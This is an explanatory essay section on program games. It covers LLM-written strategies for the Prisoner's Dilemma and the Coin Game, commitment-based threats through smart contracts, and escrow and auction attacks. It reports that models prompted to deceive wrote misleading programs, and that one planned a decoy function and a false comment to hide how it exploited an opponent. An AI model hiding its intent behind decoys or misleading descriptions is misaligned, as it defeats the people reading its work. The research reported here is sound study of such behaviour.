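Language models have since made such programs much easier to write. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can understand a strategy from its code. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names and comments were missing, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a random string. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

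An error rate of 12% would be too high for Bob, who can safely refuse a selective threatener only if she misreads him less than 1 time in 11. But many of the test programs were long, while a refusal policy can be a few lines that are hard to misread. Newer models would probably also make fewer mistakes.

In the main experiment, two copies of Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each copy saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program to play the game. The programs could read each other's current code while playing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten matches for each pairing in each of two games.

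- In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs played ten rounds.
- In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour also costs the other player 2 points.

Some models were prompted to maximise their score, some were prompted to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some were allowed to mislead the opponent whenever it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one.

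The cooperative models mostly wrote defences against exploitation, sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program, and rarely tried to exploit anyone. The deceptive models tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading programs with any frequency. Models that simply maximised their score mixed defence with exploitation. All three kinds earned the most against cooperative models, but the exploitation was moderate, and the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents.

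One deceptive model worked out that its opponent in the Coin Game always chose coins by the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and exploit it, and planned to hide this with a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program exploits the opponent but contains neither the decoy nor the comment. The coding instructions forbade comments, and anyone who reads the program can see the loop that predicts the opponent.

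The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Most of the adaptation therefore happened between stages, when the models read the old programs and wrote new ones, rather than within the programs.

### Did any of these programs make threats?

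The programs exploited opponents, and those that played tit-for-tat punished defection. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program that made a demand and harmed its opponent for refusing. A program could have tried this by insisting on a lopsided pattern of cooperation and defecting whenever it didn't get one, but GPT-4o's categories didn't include threats, so the results wouldn't show it. Neither game has anything like Alice's button. Taking the opponent's coin earns a point, and defecting earns more than cooperating within any one round, so a player loses nothing at the time by harming the other.

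Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which of the three kinds of model would spread in an evolving population like that of Duclaux and colleagues. In the Coin Game, the score maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, but so was an all-deceptive one. The calculation uses only the average payoff of each kind against each other kind. Models did not write new programs as the population changed, so the calculation leaves out any adaptation to a population of deceivers.

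In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two programs in each match were written separately, so both would have defected if they had required an exact match. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated 305 times out of 306. Reading code may have contributed little to this, because the prompt suggested falling back on tit-for-tat if the comparison was inconclusive. None of the programs faced an opponent written to exploit it.

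*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a similar experiment in which o4-mini wrote both players' programs in turn, each time looking for the best reply to the other player's fixed code. In three small games where both players always get the same payoff, o4-mini found the best outcome almost at once, even though one wrong combination in one of the games carried a 30-point penalty. In a harder game, where two players must meet at food on a grid and collect it together, the results varied widely and got worse in the later steps.

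Players with identical payoffs have no reason to threaten each other, so this experiment tests only coordination. The method might do badly against threats, because the best reply to an unconditional threat is to give in.

### Smart contracts

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold money and pay it out. Anyone can read the contract, and once deployed, it runs as written and its creator no longer controls it. In how it handles money, a smart contract therefore comes close to what a program game assumes about code.

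Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat a contract as a cut in the game tree that removes some of its owner's later moves. Alice could deploy a contract that removes her option to back down, and Bob would then pay. Players deploy their contracts in turn, and an earlier contract can depend on the contents of a later one. The first player can therefore tell the second which contract to deploy and commit to punishing any other choice.

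An agent that can read another's commitments can threaten to punish it for protecting itself. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives the example of the secret letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to deter.

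The threatener's contract can require the target to deploy one exact text and treat anything else as a refusal, so it doesn't have to analyze what the target's code does. Exact matching is fragile when two cooperators haven't agreed on a text, but a threatener can dictate the text.

### A worked example with three players

In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's games, a bystander can protect the target, but only by committing early enough. The threatener moves first and goes left or right. After left, the bystander chooses outcome A or B, and after right, the target chooses C or D. The numbers are each player's ranking of the outcomes, with 4 as the best.

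| Outcome | How it comes about | Threatener | Target | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Left, then the bystander's choice | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **B** | Left, then the bystander's choice | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | Right, then the target's choice | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **D** | Right, then the target's choice | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, the bystander would choose B and the target would choose C. The threatener prefers C to B and goes right, so the outcome is C.

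Now suppose the threatener can deploy a contract first, and the target can then deploy its own. The threatener's contract goes left unless the target's contract commits to D. Going left would lead to B, the target's worst outcome, so the target commits to D and the threatener gets its favourite outcome. This is a threat in Schelling's sense, because going left would also give the threatener its worst outcome.

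If the bystander can deploy a contract before the threatener and the target do, it can commit to choosing A if this threat is made. The target would then rather refuse and get A than give in and get D. The threatener would end up with A, which it likes less than C, so it doesn't make the threat. But if the bystander deploys its contract last, it can't help, because by then it knows whether it would have to choose A, and it prefers B.

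The threat also requires the target to have a contract. If only one of the three players can deploy one, the outcome stays at C, whoever that player is. The threatener moves before the target, so if the target has no contract, the threatener has nothing to respond to. The target's ability to make visible commitments exposes it to this threat.

### Escrow contracts and auctions

Landis and Schwartzbach found the same weakness in a published design for an escrow contract, which holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Suppose a digital item costs $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer, and each side adds a deposit of $20. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract checks the item. If the item is genuine, the buyer loses both the price and the deposit. If it is wrong, the buyer gets both back and the seller loses the deposit.

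An honest sale leaves the buyer $40 better off. But the seller can first deploy a contract that delivers the right item only if the buyer's contract commits to falsely disputing it. The buyer then complies, because complying gains $20 and refusing gains nothing. The seller receives $60 with or without the attack, so the result depends on assuming that a seller who is otherwise indifferent prefers to hurt the buyer. As in the three-player game, the attack works only if the buyer can also deploy a contract.

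A second escrow design resists such attacks by sending disputes to an outside judge who occasionally makes mistakes, so a seller who forces a false dispute risks losing it. Whether visible commitments make a threat possible thus depends on the rules of the game, and designers may find it hard to tell which kind of game they have. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the answer is easy to compute for two players who can see all earlier moves, but that no known method can compute it efficiently in general.

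The first player to deploy a contract can also take most of the gains. Landis and Schwartzbach's *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) considers auctions in which winners pay what they bid. In one example, three bidders compete for two identical items. An item is worth $60 to the first bidder, $80 to the second and $100 to the third, and everyone knows this. Normally the second and third bidders win and each pay just over $60.

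The $100 bidder can instead deploy a contract that bids two tiny units of money if both of the others commit to bidding one unit, and just over $60 otherwise. If they comply, the $100 bidder gets an item almost free, and each of the other two has an even chance of getting the second item. The table gives average gains, ignoring the tiny bids.

| | Without contracts | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
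| **$60 bidder** | 0 | 30 |
| **$80 bidder** | 20 | 40 |
| **$100 bidder** | 40 | 100 |
| **Seller** | 120 | 0 |

Both of the other bidders do better by complying. The $80 bidder would refuse if the lowest bidder valued the item at less than $40, because winning the normal auction would then be worth more than the even chance. With more bidders, the attack also works only if the valuations are fairly close together, though the first bidder can win over a few bidders with unusually high valuations by promising them free items.

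The contract punishes refusal with the bid its owner would have made anyway, so Schelling would call it a warning. It works mainly by letting the bidders collude against the seller. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives a case in which the buyer loses instead. A vendor who deploys first can get the buyer to commit to a purchase and a side payment that together leave the buyer with no gain.

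### What has happened on real blockchains

The auction result applies to the fee system of Ethereum, a large blockchain where users bid to have their transactions included. Landis and Schwartzbach present this as a theoretical weakness and don't claim that anyone has exploited it. Their model assumes that bidders know each other's valuations and that most of them notice and respond to the contract.

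*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) mentions the June 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The attacker used a mistake in the code to take more than four million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million, and didn't threaten anyone. The people who run Ethereum changed its software to undo the damage, and it split into two blockchains as a result. This limits how firmly a smart contract can commit its owner, because even if the owner can't change the contract, the people who run the blockchain can agree to override what it did.

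Landis and Schwartzbach's real-world example of a threat is ransomware, a program that typically encrypts the victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Victims pay if they value the files and believe that the attacker will restore them. Unlike Alice, the attacker has already done the harm and loses little by not undoing it. The victim therefore doesn't need to read any code to believe the threat, so ransomware is poor evidence on whether transparency strengthens threats.

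### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of visible refusal policies against visible threats. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's method could be adapted for one, and their experiments cost less than $50 in model fees. The game would need a button that lowers the payoff of the agent that presses it. The models would have to be free to write selective threats, unconditional threats, programs that refuse, and programs that pay only when refusing wouldn't help. They would also have to write their programs without seeing earlier ones, because otherwise the experiment would measure the value of reputation as well as the value of readable code.
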